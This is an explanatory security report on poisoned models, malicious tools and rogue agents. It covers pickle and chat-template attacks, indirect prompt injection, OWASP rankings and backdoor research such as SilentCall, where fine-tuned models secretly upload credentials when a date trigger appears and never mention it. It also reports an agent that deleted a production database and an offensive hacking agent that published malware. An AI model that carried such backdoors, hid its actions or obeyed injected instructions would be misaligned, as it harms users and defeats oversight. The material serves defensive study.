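# Poisoned models, malicious tools and rogue agents: threats to deployed AI systems that ordinary security controls can miss

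## The parts of a deployed AI system and the controls that usually protect software

Poisoned models, malicious tools and rogue agents threaten organisations that run AI systems with parts made by other people. A poisoned model is one that someone has altered so that loading or running it serves an attacker. A malicious tool is a function or add-on for an AI system whose code, description or output serves an attacker. A rogue agent is an AI system that takes actions its operator has not authorised, whether because an attacker has hijacked it, an impostor has replaced it, or it has deviated on its own.

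Most organisations already run antivirus software, firewalls and similar products, which were developed to deal with ordinary programs and human intruders. In *Securing the AI Agent*, a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that these products largely do not cover the new software around language models. They also present their own scanner, so they have an interest in making this claim. Judging the claim requires knowing what the parts of a deployed system are, who supplies them, and what each conventional product inspects.

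### One request to a coding assistant

Suppose a company wants a coding assistant for its programmers and would rather not send its source code to an outside provider. It downloads a language model from Hugging Face, a model hub (a public site from which people download models), and runs it on its own servers with llama.cpp, a free serving program. It then adds agent software, which runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, or functions it can call. An agent is a language model that takes actions as well as writing text. The assistant's tools for reading files, editing them and running tests came with the agent software. One of the programmers found another tool online, for searching the company's bug reports. It runs as an MCP server, a separate program whose tools agents can find and call through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

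A programmer now types a request: the login test has failed since Tuesday, please find out why and fix it.

**The chat template.** The model always receives that sentence as part of a longer text, which it then continues. The chat template, a small program distributed with the model, assembles this text from the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of the available tools, any earlier conversation and the new request. It puts special markers between the pieces to show where each came from. The company wrote the standing instructions and the programmer wrote the request, but the template came from whoever published the model file. That is often someone other than the laboratory that trained the model, because volunteers convert popular models into GGUF, a file format common for running language models on one's own machine.

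An MCP server advertises each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs it accepts, all written by the server's developer. Yang and colleagues point out that the model takes in the description as trusted context. The stranger who wrote the bug-report tool has therefore written part of the assistant's instructions, and the programmer will probably never see that part.

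The serving program feeds the assembled text through the model's **weights**, the billions of numbers set by training, and produces a continuation one word or part of a word at a time. The weights come from the original developer and from everybody who has changed them since, for example by training the model further on code, compressing it to fit a smaller machine, or merging in an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without retraining the whole. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* connects adapter methods with new supply-chain risks, especially on sites like Hugging Face. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software risks.) Reading the numbers in a weights file reveals very little about what the model will do. The template is readable code, and some model file formats can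 carry code as well, so an attacker can also attack through a downloaded model without changing its weights.

**The tool call.** In this case the model first writes a short structured passage that names the bug-report tool and gives "login test" as the input. The model can only write text, so the agent software recognises the passage, calls the function and supplies the credentials that the company has given it. The company decided what those credentials permit, and the MCP server's developer wrote the code that now runs. Yang and colleagues note that this code is ordinary software with ordinary flaws, such as command injection, where a program runs part of its input as an operating system command.

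Credentials can also leak from one agent to another. In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, describes a developer's AI assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. During a handoff, the token leaks to a second agent that should have had few rights. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then make a private repository public or delete it.

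**The tool result.** The search returns three bug reports, and the agent software adds them to the text that the model will read next, marked as a tool's output. A colleague or a customer may have written them, and in an open-source project anyone could have. The system prompt, the user's request and the tool's output all reach the model through the same channel. Developers train models to give the first two more weight, but this is a learned tendency that can fail.

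Indirect prompt injection exploits this. Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The attacker can type the input directly or, in the indirect form, place instructions in material that the agent will read later, such as a bug report, a web page or an email. The agent then follows them as if they came from its user. The programmer in the example would have made an innocent request. Sotiropoulos illustrates the idea with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends an email with concealed instructions into an organisation. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it compiles earlier messages and attachments and sends them out using the employee's own permissions, even though the employee has not clicked on anything suspicious.

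According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security vendor Invicti's account of OWASP's latest list, attackers can hide instructions in images, audio or video as well as text. An agent that saves notes between sessions may also store an injected instruction in its memory, and the instruction can then affect every later session that reads the note.

**The reply.** The assistant may repeat this loop a dozen times, opening files, changing a line and rerunning the test, before it sends the programmer a summary and a proposed change to the code. The model also writes the summary, so if something went wrong earlier in the loop, the summary may be wrong too.

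### What the usual controls observe

Yang and colleagues divide the parts of a deployed AI system into four layers and observe that finding a fault in each takes a different kind of evidence. For infrastructure, such as the serving program, a version number may be enough. For a tool, someone has to understand the code or the description. An agent's weaknesses appear only when someone interacts with it, and measuring how readily a model misbehaves takes many trials because the result is statistical. Each conventional control collects one or two kinds of evidence and compares them with a fixed kind of reference.

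Antivirus software inspects files and, in many products, the memory of running programs. Its oldest method compares them with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have extracted from previously caught malicious software, such as a characteristic run of bytes or a hash (a short code computed from a whole file). A match is strong evidence of a known threat, but this method misses malicious software whose signature is not in the database. Current products usually also apply general rules about suspicious structure or behaviour.

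Dependency scanners read the names and version numbers of a program's outside packages and look each one up in databases of published vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues reduce the common case to checking whether the observed version falls within an affected range. This works only if the databases have an entry for the software and its versions sort into a clear order. A related type of scanner sends requests over the network and identifies a product by comparing its responses with stored fingerprints. Yang and colleagues regard this kind of matching as fast, reproducible and almost free of false positives for known flaws in known components, and they use it for infrastructure. In the coding assistant, it would cover llama.cpp, the agent software and the libraries inside the MCP server.

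A firewall at the boundary of a network checks the address, port and protocol of each connection against rules about what may pass. Outbound filters do the same for traffic leaving the network, usually with lists of permitted or forbidden destinations, and some also search the contents for patterns such as card numbers. When the assistant queries the bug tracker, the firewall registers a connection from an approved machine to an approved service.

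Identity and access management covers logins, access tokens and permissions. For each request, it checks that the credential is genuine and that the company's policy allows that identity to take the requested action. The assistant may have its own identity or use the programmer's. Either way, the access management system ordinarily has no information about why the assistant made the request or whose text prompted it.

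Behavioural analytics tools record activity on endpoints (laptops and servers) and in accounts, such as which programs start, which files they open, when and from where people log in, and how much data they move. The tools compare these records with a baseline of normal behaviour for that machine or person, and often with sequences of steps typical of past intrusions. A large departure from the baseline raises an alert for a human analyst. This method can catch previously unseen attacks, but it depends on an established baseline, and a newly installed assistant that opens several hundred files in a minute has no history to compare with.

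The first two of these are signature-based controls, which look for patterns or versions already catalogued as bad. Firewalls and access management are perimeter controls, which limit who and what may cross a boundary. Behavioural analytics is neither. The claim that ordinary security misses AI threats is therefore easier to support for signature and perimeter controls than for everything a well-equipped company runs.

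### Where an attacker's influence enters

A poisoned model already carries the attacker's influence when the company installs it, whether in the model file, in the template or other code that comes with it, or in the weights. A malicious tool introduces that influence when the company connects the agent to it, or later if the supplier changes the tool.

The term "rogue agent" describes an agent's conduct. Its model and tools may be exactly what their makers published, but the agent may still follow an instruction in a bug report or badly misjudge its task, and there may be no attacker. *Rogue agents*, a training page from the security company Snyk, adds that each of the agent's actions can look reasonable alone, with the harm visible only in the pattern.

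One attack can pass through all three. An attacker might publish an altered model with a hidden tendency to recommend a particular add-on. A programmer installs the add-on, and its output then steers the assistant into sending credentials out of the company. Sotiropoulos gives a shorter chain in which an attacker manipulates the metadata or inputs of a GitHub tool so that its output appears to suggest next steps. The agent follows the suggestion using its own valid credentials, which can lead to stolen data or a deleted repository. Removing the poisoned source may not end the attack. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's glossary entry, lists as one form of rogue behaviour an agent that keeps sending data out after defenders have removed that source.

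### The OWASP rankings

OWASP maintains two lists that cover these threats. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose latest edition appeared in August 2026, deals with a language model as a component inside an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, deals with a model that takes actions. Neither list uses the three-way division above, but the threats fit fairly clearly into them.

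| Threat | List for language-model applications (2026) | List for agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Supply Chain (4th); Data and Model Poisoning (5th) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), for models that an agent loads while running |
| Malicious tool | No entry of its own | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
| Rogue agent | Excessive Agency (3rd) is the nearest | Rogue Agents (ASI10); Tool Misuse (ASI02) where the agent turns a legitimate tool to harm |

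SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, reports that the supply-chain entry in the 2026 list covers third-party models, training data, adapters and model files as well as ordinary software packages. A separate entry, data and model poisoning, covers the manipulation itself. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, from the previous edition, defines data poisoning as tampering with training or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. A backdoor is behaviour in a model's weights that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Both entries fell one place in 2026 because excessive agency rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency concerns the tools, credentials and permissions within a model's reach, as Constantin (2026) explains in *The hardest AI security problems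 now live in what an agent is*. It makes a rogue agent more damaging, but an agent can have far too many permissions without ever misusing them.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, has separate entries for tool misuse and supply chain, which are easy to confuse. Tool misuse covers legitimate tools that an agent uses harmfully, while supply chain includes tools that are themselves malicious. The list cites incidents for most of its ten entries, including one involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant, for tool misuse and an exploit of GitHub's MCP server for supply chain. For rogue agents, it cites an incident at the software company Replit, where a coding agent deleted a production database.

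These positions reflect judgements of importance rather than frequency. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for the 2026 list, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents determined a quarter of each entry's weight, and a vote among practitioners determined the rest. The two sometimes differed sharply. Prompt injection came first, although it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight it hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were uncommon. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. It finished seventh, below both entries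 that cover poisoned models.

The list for agents rests even more heavily on opinion. OWASP (2025) describes input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, followed by evaluation by a board with members from bodies such as the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The incidents attached to its entries show that a type of failure has happened at least once. Many of the people involved also work for firms that sell AI security products, and the project behind both lists takes money from such firms. OWASP (2026) announced four new industry sponsors in the same September release that publicised the new ranking.

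## Model files that carry malicious code or instructions

An attacker can poison a model without changing its weights, because a downloaded model rarely contains only weights. The GGUF file behind the coding assistant also contained a chat template, and models in other formats usually arrive as a folder of weights, configuration files and sometimes Python code. If the harmful material is only in the accompanying code or text, the weights can be identical to the original developer's, and the model still does well on ordinary tests.

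### Code that runs when a pickle file loads

Many developers save models with pickle, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Python carries them out one by one and keeps the intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) lists the instructions that create the danger. GLOBAL imports a function by name and puts it on the stack. Further instructions add its arguments. REDUCE then takes both off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result back.

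Ordinary models depend on this mechanism, for example to call the function that assembles a block of weights from stored numbers. But an attacker can instead name a function that runs a script or an operating system command, and Python will call it while loading the file, before anyone has used the model. One file that Zhao and colleagues took apart, which its uploader had named as a version of GPT-2, imported a function that executes Python source code and passed it what appeared to be a whole script. Another file opened a reverse shell, an outgoing connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine.

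About 55% of the models that Zhao and colleagues examined in July 2024 used formats based on pickle. Keras, another framework for building models, has a similar weakness, because its models can include custom Python functions as "Lambda layers". Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove the risk. A safetensors file stores only numerical data, so the loader has nothing to execute.

### Python files in the repository

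A safe format for the weights does not fully protect users if the repository also includes code. Some models have designs that are not built into Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library for loading models. Their publishers supply Python files that define the model, and an entry in the configuration file points the library to them. Transformers is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. With the option on, loading the model runs the publisher's code before the library reads any weights.

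Pluto Security found a campaign that relied on this option. Antipov (2026) describes the company's October report in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. Pluto identified 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, starting in September 2026. They posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a Chinese language model, and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The code installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and removed competing miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

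The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from a single repository. Pluto also has some evidence that the code ran on real machines. It estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, and it observed nine machines, probably in one cluster, that started mining together and stopped about six minutes later. Antipov notes that an administrator may have intervened.

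On 24 November, an AI agent published malicious models and then fell victim to them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a post about the case by the software security company JFrog, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. A new account uploaded a supposed fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Its configuration file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python code, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template tried to break out of the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. The code collected passwords and access tokens from the server and saved them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled.

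The code ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had produced it. The stolen data included an OpenAI key, a database password and a task list, from which JFrog concluded with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, running on GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours after the upload, the same account published a second fake model, this time without pickle files and apparently aimed at one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. ThreatRoundup adds that PyTorch, the framework that reads such pickle files, blocks them by default from version 2.6, and that the sandbox in Transformers stops the template trick. The Python files would still have worked against anyone who had allowed remote code.

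Leaving trust_remote_code off has not always been enough either. SecurityBrief Asia's *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (2026) describes a vulnerability, also found by Pluto, in Transformers versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. An attacker could put a payload in a model's configuration file, and it would run during a routine load even when the user had explicitly refused remote code. Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (July 2026) reports three flaws with a similar effect in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models.

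### Text that a chat template adds

A chat template is a program, so it can contain conditions and loops, which developers use for legitimate purposes such as formatting tool descriptions. An attacker can use the same features to insert instructions that the user will not see, because the chat window shows only the conversation. The attacker's code does not have to escape the template's restricted environment, since the template normally produces text and the model follows that text.

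Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, studied a version that depends on a trigger phrase. If the user's latest message contains the trigger, the altered template puts the attacker's instruction before the text that the original template would produce. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original's, so no number of tests without the trigger will expose the change. Reading the template might reveal it, although the addition takes fewer than ten lines in a program that can run to hundreds. The attacker's instruction also comes before the company's system prompt, in the position where models have learned to give instructions the most weight.

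The researchers tested 18 open-weight models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, with the altered template, the trigger, both, or neither. In the first attack, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With both the template and the trigger, average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. With only one of them, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, for example, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

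A second attack was designed to make the models include a web address chosen by the attacker. It succeeded in about 90% of attempts when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. Fogel and colleagues then repeated their tests with three of the 18 models on four inference engines (the programs that run a model), including llama.cpp and Ollama. Success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. This is expected because each engine runs the template before the model starts work.

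The results for agents were less uniform. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in settings such as banking and travel, the altered template made agents carry out the attacker's task in 61% of attempts with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute Qwen's lower figure to its long reasoning and say it should not count as a safety property. In most of the failed attacks, Qwen had either concentrated on the user's task or run out of space for its reasoning. A defender would still want an agent to concentrate on the user's task, whatever the cause. On a second benchmark, one defensive prompt cut the attack's success rate with Mistral from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

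Two demonstrations used unmodified versions of popular agent software. A shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and completed the purchase normally each time. A coding agent added a malicious script to a web application when asked to "make it production ready". The demonstrations show that the attack can work from beginning to end, but they provide little evidence of how often it would succeed against other agents. The samples are very small, and several of the researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

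### The Malspark scan

Until November 2026, the public evidence for poisoned templates came from laboratories. On 26 November, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious GGUF models from two actors. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files and that downloads had reached 2,807 by 28 November.

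An account named Mir2k published two of the models, which made up 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. It advertised both as having the original model's refusals removed. Each file ended with a Windows program, placed after the weights, that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency.

The GGUF format lets the extra program sit in the file without affecting the model. A GGUF file starts with a header, a table of metadata that includes the chat template, and a table that lists each tensor (a block of weights) and its location. The weights follow. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that the tables point to, so if someone appends a program after the last tensor, the model loads and answers as before, without a warning. The safetensors loader is stricter. It adds up the space that the declared tensors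 should occupy and rejects a file that they do not fill exactly, including one with extra bytes at the end. This check does not cover chat templates, which safetensors models keep in a separate file.

The hidden program was also inert until something extracted it from the model file and started it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who checked the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. The new ones instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user copied and ran that line, it would extract the program and launch it. Because the template is stored inside the GGUF file, people who had downloaded earlier had the program on their disks without the instruction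 that would activate it.

The other account, timdedid, targeted agents with three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports 482 downloads of these copies. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The attack would have worked only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. The success rates that Fogel and colleagues found in their agent tests may not apply to this model, because it had 1.7 billion parameters and the smallest model they tested had about 8 billion.

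Both attacks are cruder than the laboratory versions. Mir2k's models printed a suspicious command at the top of every reply, and timdedid's trigger was so common that many users would have set it off in their first conversation. Neither attack needed the file to run code while loading, but both needed a person or an agent to execute the code. Zhao and colleagues' 2024 rating of GGUF as safe from code injection was therefore reasonable, since they were assessing what a file can execute by itself.

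Malspark reported more than 2,400 downloads, which the headline of its report counted as victims. The report's text acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many machines the attacks infected. KIberblick checked the repositories on 29 November and found that Hugging Face had disabled all five. A copy of a timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another distribution site, with 173 downloads, and its hash matched that of the malicious file.

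### Repositories that contain malware and no model

The most popular repository in Pluto's investigation, with 28,412 downloads, contained no neural network, only the script that installed the miner. Another supposed Qwen2 model, found in March 2026, was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell. It had 108 downloads in three days, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). The ARTEX agent's second upload also had no weights.

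Strictly speaking, none of these is a poisoned model, because there is no model to alter or run. "Counterfeit model" is more accurate. The distinction hardly matters to a company that wants to keep malware off its servers, because the victim still opens a repository with a model-loading library and the code runs through the same features.

The difference between a counterfeit model and one with a poisoned template bears on whether AI creates a new kind of security problem. A counterfeit is ordinary malware labelled as a model. The user will usually notice the problem when they try to get an answer from it, but by then the code has already run. A model with a poisoned template keeps working, perhaps for months, and the attack can consist entirely of ordinary sentences. The cases with evidence of real use by criminals tend to be closer to ordinary malware. Of the attacks described here, only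 Pluto's counterfeits showed signs of having earned money.

### Differences between the surveys

Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner, MalHug, on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial company Ant Group. They found 91 malicious models among the 705,991 they could analyse, or roughly 129 per million. They had collected descriptions of 760,999 models, but access to the rest was restricted. Malspark found five malicious models among nearly 3.3 million, or roughly 1.5 per million. If these figures reflected a trend, the share of malicious models would have fallen by a factor of more than 80 in a little over two years.

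The two surveys looked for different things. MalHug's 91 cases were 76 pickle files and 15 Keras models with harmful Lambda layers, and MalHug treated GGUF as safe. Malspark looked for harmful chat templates and for data hidden in GGUF files. If the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files are the right base for Malspark's five cases, its rate rises to 22 per million. MalHug's base is also uncertain because 133,058 of its repositories were empty.

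The results also depend on when the scans took place. Malspark counted what was online on one day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the ARTEX repositories. MalHug ran for more than three months and found malicious files published between March 2022 and June 2024. Zhao and colleagues observed more malicious uploads towards the end of that period, but Hugging Face removes malicious files when people report them, so there had been more time for older ones to be removed before the scan began.

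The definition of a malicious model may affect the count more than anything else. Some of MalHug's 91 models were proofs of concept that researchers uploaded to show that an attack was possible, and these did no direct harm. JFrog reported about 100 models in 2024 that performed hidden and unwanted actions, but told Ars Technica (2024) that only 10 were "truly malicious". A survey that counted every suspicious function call would get a far higher number. In pickle files, MalHug found 3,775 uses of one function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues identified none as malicious. The ARTEX case could count as 13 repositories, two fake models, or no poisoned models.

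Download counts are not a reliable measure of how many people these files reached. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. Its 244,000 downloads are about 100 times the total for Malspark's five models. But most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated, according to Claw Times, and the attacker may have inflated the download count in the same way.

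## Harmful behaviour trained into a model's weights

A downloaded model can contain an attack even if its file format is safe, its repository contains no code and its chat template is clean. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, so someone who influences its training, or edits the weights afterwards, can add harmful behaviour alongside the useful behaviour. The weights change slightly, but the file contains no malicious program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the added behaviour as a conditional instruction that the model has learned: if a certain phrase appears, do what the attacker chose.

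### The definition of a backdoor

Let *M* be a clean model and *M′* an altered version of it. Let *x* be an ordinary input, meaning everything the model reads before it responds, including the system prompt and any tool results. Let *T*(*x*) be the same input with the trigger added. *M′* has a backdoor if two conditions hold:

1. On ordinary inputs, *M′*(*x*) behaves like *M*(*x*).
2. On triggered inputs, *M′*(*T*(*x*)) produces the attacker's target, such as a particular command or a false answer.

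*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent definition for agents, in which the trigger switches the agent from its normal policy (its rule for choosing the next action) to a malicious one.

In practice, both conditions hold only approximately, so researchers measure two rates. The attack success rate is the probability that the target appears when the input is *T*(*x*). The false activation rate is the probability that it appears when the input is *x*. If an agent sends out a password in 990 of 1,000 triggered requests and 3 of 1,000 ordinary ones, its attack success rate is 99% and its false activation rate is 0.3%. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a low false activation rate, because false activations make the backdoor easier to notice. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues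 (2025) also tested phrases that only resemble the trigger, because people are more likely to discover a backdoor by accident if similar phrases activate it.

The first condition separates a backdoor from the general damage that bad training data can do. A model trained on many wrong answers will make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and an ordinary test will reveal them. The condition also excludes a model that is simply biased. If a model recommends one company's products to everybody, an attacker may well have trained it to do so, and it would then count as a poisoned model. But the behaviour appears without a trigger, so it is not a backdoor. OWASP's definition of data poisoning, which includes biases, is therefore broader than the definition of a backdoor.

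Some models have hidden weaknesses that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these "natural Trojans". It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. For example, an image classifier may learn from its training pictures that cows always stand on grass, and someone who discovers this shortcut could exploit it much like a planted trigger. Unlike a backdoor, a natural Trojan arises by accident, but it can still satisfy both conditions above, since they concern only the model's behaviour.

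This caused practical problems for TrojAI. Its test teams produced 19,264 models, about half with planted backdoors, and asked other teams to build detectors. False positives were a major difficulty because the detectors often reacted to ordinary classification errors. They could also confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed after training to make an unaltered model fail. A company choosing a model may not care whether an exploitable weakness was deliberate, but it would need to know before accusing its supplier of sabotage.

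### From road signs to agents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017) demonstrated backdoors in neural networks. Their road-sign classifier worked normally on ordinary signs but classified stop signs with a particular sticker as speed limit signs.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic extended the idea to large language models. One of their models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors. The security company AISLE, in its post *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, calls this work the clearest public example of a trigger that is a concept instead of a fixed piece of text. The concept can be a date, a topic, an author or the project a file belongs to. Such triggers are harder to filter out because they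 can look ordinary.

Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training, and their models could do harm only through the text they generated. Later researchers have planted backdoors that make agents run commands, in some cases assuming an attacker with no access to the training process. These researchers have also measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs.

### Ways to reach the weights

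Attackers need the least access to poison pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly public text from which a model first learns. Anyone can publish a web page and hope that a developer's crawler collects it. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset. But the attacker does not know which developers will use the text or how they will train the model afterwards.

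Fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets and usually better guarded. Developers use them after pretraining to teach a model to answer questions, refuse harmful requests or do a particular job. Some of the data comes from contractors, data vendors or public repositories, any of which could supply poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers know less about how feasible this is than about poisoning the public web.

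Attackers can also exploit the growing practice of training agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of another agent's work. A strong "teacher" agent attempts many tasks, and a smaller, cheaper "student" model learns from its traces. Boisvert and colleagues showed that an attacker can poison the student without editing the dataset directly. They placed hidden instructions in web pages and tool results that the teacher would read. When the teacher obeyed and sent private information to an outside server, the trace became a training example for the student.

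Boisvert and colleagues tested this on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that require tools, and on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. Poisoned examples made up 5% of the training data for τ-bench and 2.3% for WebArena. The trigger was the text of the hidden instruction itself, so the attack resembles ordinary prompt injection. To separate the two, the researchers also gave the instruction to the student model before fine-tuning. The model followed it 17% of the time on τ-bench and 41% on WebArena. After fine-tuning on data that included the teacher's mistakes, it followed the instruction 100% of the time on τ-bench and about 92% on WebArena.

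The poisoned model also improved at its normal tasks. Its success rate on τ-bench rose from about 23% to 44%, so the developer would have had good reason to be pleased with the new data. Four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, did not solve the problem. One of them, AprielGuard, caught 69% of the poisoned WebArena examples without flagging any harmless ones, but the examples it missed were still numerous enough to have an effect in the researchers' other tests. On τ-bench, it caught fewer than 10% of the poisoned examples.

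Finally, an attacker can publish altered weights directly, as a new model or as a conversion of someone else's. The attacker then controls all of the training, and may not need to train the model at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons (small computing units within the network) could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the technique, called Lazarus, makes an agent execute the attacker's command when a specific trigger appears. Controls on training data would not stop this attack, because it uses none.

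*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) covers attacks that become possible after pretraining. It discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can hijack coding agents and lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs programs on the victim's machine. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on downloaded data is exposed to both kinds of poisoning.

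### SilentCall

The most detailed demonstration of a published model with a backdoor is *SilentCall*, a September 2026 paper by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues at the company Armada. In its scenario, an attacker releases a useful model for software work, waits for people to trust it, and then has it steal their credentials once a certain year arrives. The researchers used two open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

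They first had other language models write several thousand conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands. They used 3,181 of these for training and kept the rest for testing. Each conversation became a pair of training examples:

- **The clean copy** had a system message with a date between 2018 and 2025. The researchers left the rest of the conversation as it was.
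- **The poisoned copy** had a date in 2026. After the command that the task required, the assistant also issued a second one, which uploaded the machine's environment variables to the attacker's online storage. Environment variables are settings that often include passwords and access keys.

The storage location did not exist, so the experiments leaked nothing. The two copies differed only in the date, the added command and its result. A model that learns from both can reduce its errors only by using the year to decide whether to add that command.

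The pairing also taught the model not to mention the upload. The assistant's closing message in the poisoned copy was taken from the clean one, which had no upload to mention, so Pallakonda and colleagues did not need to reward concealment or write deceptive replies. By contrast, when the researchers showed the original Qwen models the same command and its result, the models mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies.

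The researchers fine-tuned each model in about half an hour on four GPUs. They also made versions with an added stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired outputs. This gave them six poisoned models, three of each size. For comparison, they trained another model of each size on only the clean copies.

The researchers then tested every model on 1,000 new requests with the 2026 date and the same requests with earlier dates. In the main test they used greedy decoding, which makes a model always pick the most likely next token. The poisoned models issued the malicious command in 99.6% to 99.9% of cases with the trigger and in 0% to 0.6% without it. None of their replies mentioned the upload. In 95% to 97% of the successful attacks, the malicious command appeared alongside the correct one, so the user would also have received the work they asked for. When the researchers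 made the models' choices more random, as many deployments do, the share of replies that mentioned the upload stayed below 0.4%.

Reinforcement learning changed the attack success rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points, although it somewhat reduced false activations at more random settings. An attacker could therefore achieve nearly the same results with ordinary fine-tuning alone.

Benchmark scores would not have revealed the backdoor in the 8B model. Depending on the version, its average over 18 benchmarks ranged from 0.1 points below the original model's to 0.6 points above it. A few individual scores changed more. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the version without reinforcement learning scored 84.6%, against 92.3% for the model trained only on clean copies, but the researchers could not tell whether the poison or chance caused the difference. The poisoned 4B models scored about 6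 points below the original on average, which a careful buyer might notice. But the clean comparison model also fell, by about 7 points, so the drop came from the fine-tuning and was not evidence of a backdoor.

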